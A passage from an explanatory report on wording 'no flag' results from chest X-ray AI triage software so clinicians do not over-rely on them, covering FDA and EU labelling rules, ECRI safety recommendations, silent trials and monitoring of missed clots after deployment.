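> The software found nothing to flag on one frontal chest X-ray, which it checked for collapsed lung, pneumonia and lung nodules. In our test it missed 3 of 60 large collapsed lungs and 16 of 40 small ones. No radiologist has read this X-ray yet. The software did not look for a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta or a heart attack, and a chest X-ray cannot rule these out. This result is not a reason to skip or delay a D-dimer test, CT, ECG or heart blood tests that you would have ordered without it.

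The first version makes a claim about the patient's chest that the hospital's test does not support. The second names the data, the task and the misses, which doctors may be mistaken about. It also says when to examine further. A third message should cover X-rays that the program could not analyse.

With 8,282 unflagged patients a year, the department's doctors would see the longer text about 23 times a day and would soon stop reading it. The hospital can shorten it by matching it to the reason for the X-ray on the order form. The line about clots would appear for a doctor who typed "short of breath" but not for one who typed "check position of feeding tube".

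No published trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to different wordings of a negative AI result and measured what they did next. The closest evidence is discouraging, since reminders of what the model lacked did not significantly improve people's estimates in the house-price experiment, and some clinicians have followed wrong advice even after a warning. A hospital could test the wording by showing "No flag" alone in some weeks and the full text in others, then comparing how many breathless patients get a D-dimer test or a CT.

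Until someone has done that, the wording should supplement other safeguards. The hospital can add the clot assessment to the standard orders for breathless patients, so that it happens unless a doctor cancels it. That works even if the doctor never looks at the program's message.

Wording will matter more if programs start to write whole reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft a preliminary report for a radiologist to check. In 2026 the FDA gave both products its Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. A fluent paragraph ending in "no acute abnormality" looks much like a radiologist's conclusion, so a reader may forget to ask which diseases the program could have found.

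### What the rules ask for

US federal regulation already requires labelling for triage software to describe situations in which the software may fail or perform below expectations. The maker must also test the software on enough cases from important groups of patients. But the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE based on a test in which radiologists set the reference standard from the same X-rays that the program analysed. A maker can evidently comply without counting any pneumothorax that the X-rays did not show.

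In January 2025 the FDA proposed broader advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. The FDA encourages makers to explain in plain labelling what the AI does, what its limitations are and how to use it, according to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

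In July 2026 the document was still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda places the final version on the agency's B-list, which ranks below its A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even if the document is finalized, makers will not have to follow its recommendations.

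The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August covering chatbots and report-writing programs, and asked for comments. The paper creates no requirements. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering two scales of risk. One rises as a program moves from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other rises with the harm a wrong output could cause.

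The imaginary program would move up both scales if the hospital used it to send patients home instead of to order a queue, even if its code stayed the same. The FDA may also want makers to test whether such a device stays within its stated purpose and explains uncertainty, according to The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. If the agency turned that idea into guidance, a test like the one with the footballer's knee X-ray would fit under it.

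The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to state a device's intended purpose, performance, residual risks and any limitations on its use. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to describe known circumstances in which a high-risk AI system may endanger health, but this duty did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

A maker could satisfy the wording of these American and European texts with a general warning that the software may miss disease. None specifically calls for a test on patients whose disease the input data cannot show. A hospital that wants such a test has to request it in the purchase contract or run it itself.

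ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked AI in diagnosis first on its list of patient safety concerns for 2026. Its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* warns that hospitals risk more missed, late or wrong diagnoses if they use these systems without good safeguards and supervision by clinicians. The ranking is based on incident reports, research and expert opinion, and does not include an estimate of how many patients AI has harmed.

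ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* names overreliance as a particular danger and tells organisations to make sure clinicians understand what a system can and cannot do. The American Hospital Association's article *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists ECRI's 14 recommendations. They include recording when staff use AI and how it affects the diagnosis, and training staff to report errors. Records of AI use would help a hospital find patients whose doctors had relied on an unflagged result. The 14 recommendations do not include testing AI on diseases that its input data cannot show.

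### Running the program where nobody can see it

Good results on a challenge set do not guarantee that the program will work on the hospital's daily X-rays. Before showing doctors the program's flags, the hospital can run a silent trial, in which the program analyses every new X-ray and stores its results where the staff treating the patients cannot see them. The National Law Review mentions this method among the ways makers of generative AI devices might show the FDA that their products work in real care.

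A three-month silent trial would cover about 2,500 of the department's patients. Based on the table of yearly cases, the hospital would expect the program to flag about 17% of them. If it flags 30%, or fails to analyse one X-ray in ten, something about the department's patients or equipment probably differs from the test set, and the hospital can look for the cause before anyone relies on the program. The trial would include only about 38 clots and two aortic tears, so it cannot replace the challenge set for rare diseases.

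If doctors cannot see the program's flags, the flags cannot prompt them to order extra CTs, which removes one source of verification bias. Some bias remains, since a suspicious-looking X-ray may prompt both a flag and a CT. The hospital also needs a plan for emergencies. If the program flags a large pneumothorax that nobody has reported, a doctor outside the treating team should check the X-ray at once and alert the ward.

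A silent trial cannot show how doctors will behave once they see "No flag", so the hospital should keep linking unflagged patients to their later diagnoses after the program goes live. Thirty days of CT reports, laboratory results and death records should reveal most of the clots and aortic tears that doctors missed at first, while finding small lung cancers takes a year or more of registry data. The count will miss patients who went to another hospital unless a regional or national register covers both hospitals.

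The table predicts 123 unflagged clots a year, but the missing flag does no harm if doctors find the clot with the usual tests at the first visit. It is more useful to count the unflagged patients who go home without those tests and come back with a clot. Suppose 6 patients a year came back in this way before the hospital had the program, and 12 do so in its first year. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the hospital would have to count for longer or pool its figures with other hospitals. But it can read the 12 records straight away, and if several mention a negative AI result and no D-dimer test, it has enough reason to change the wording or stop showing doctors unflagged results.
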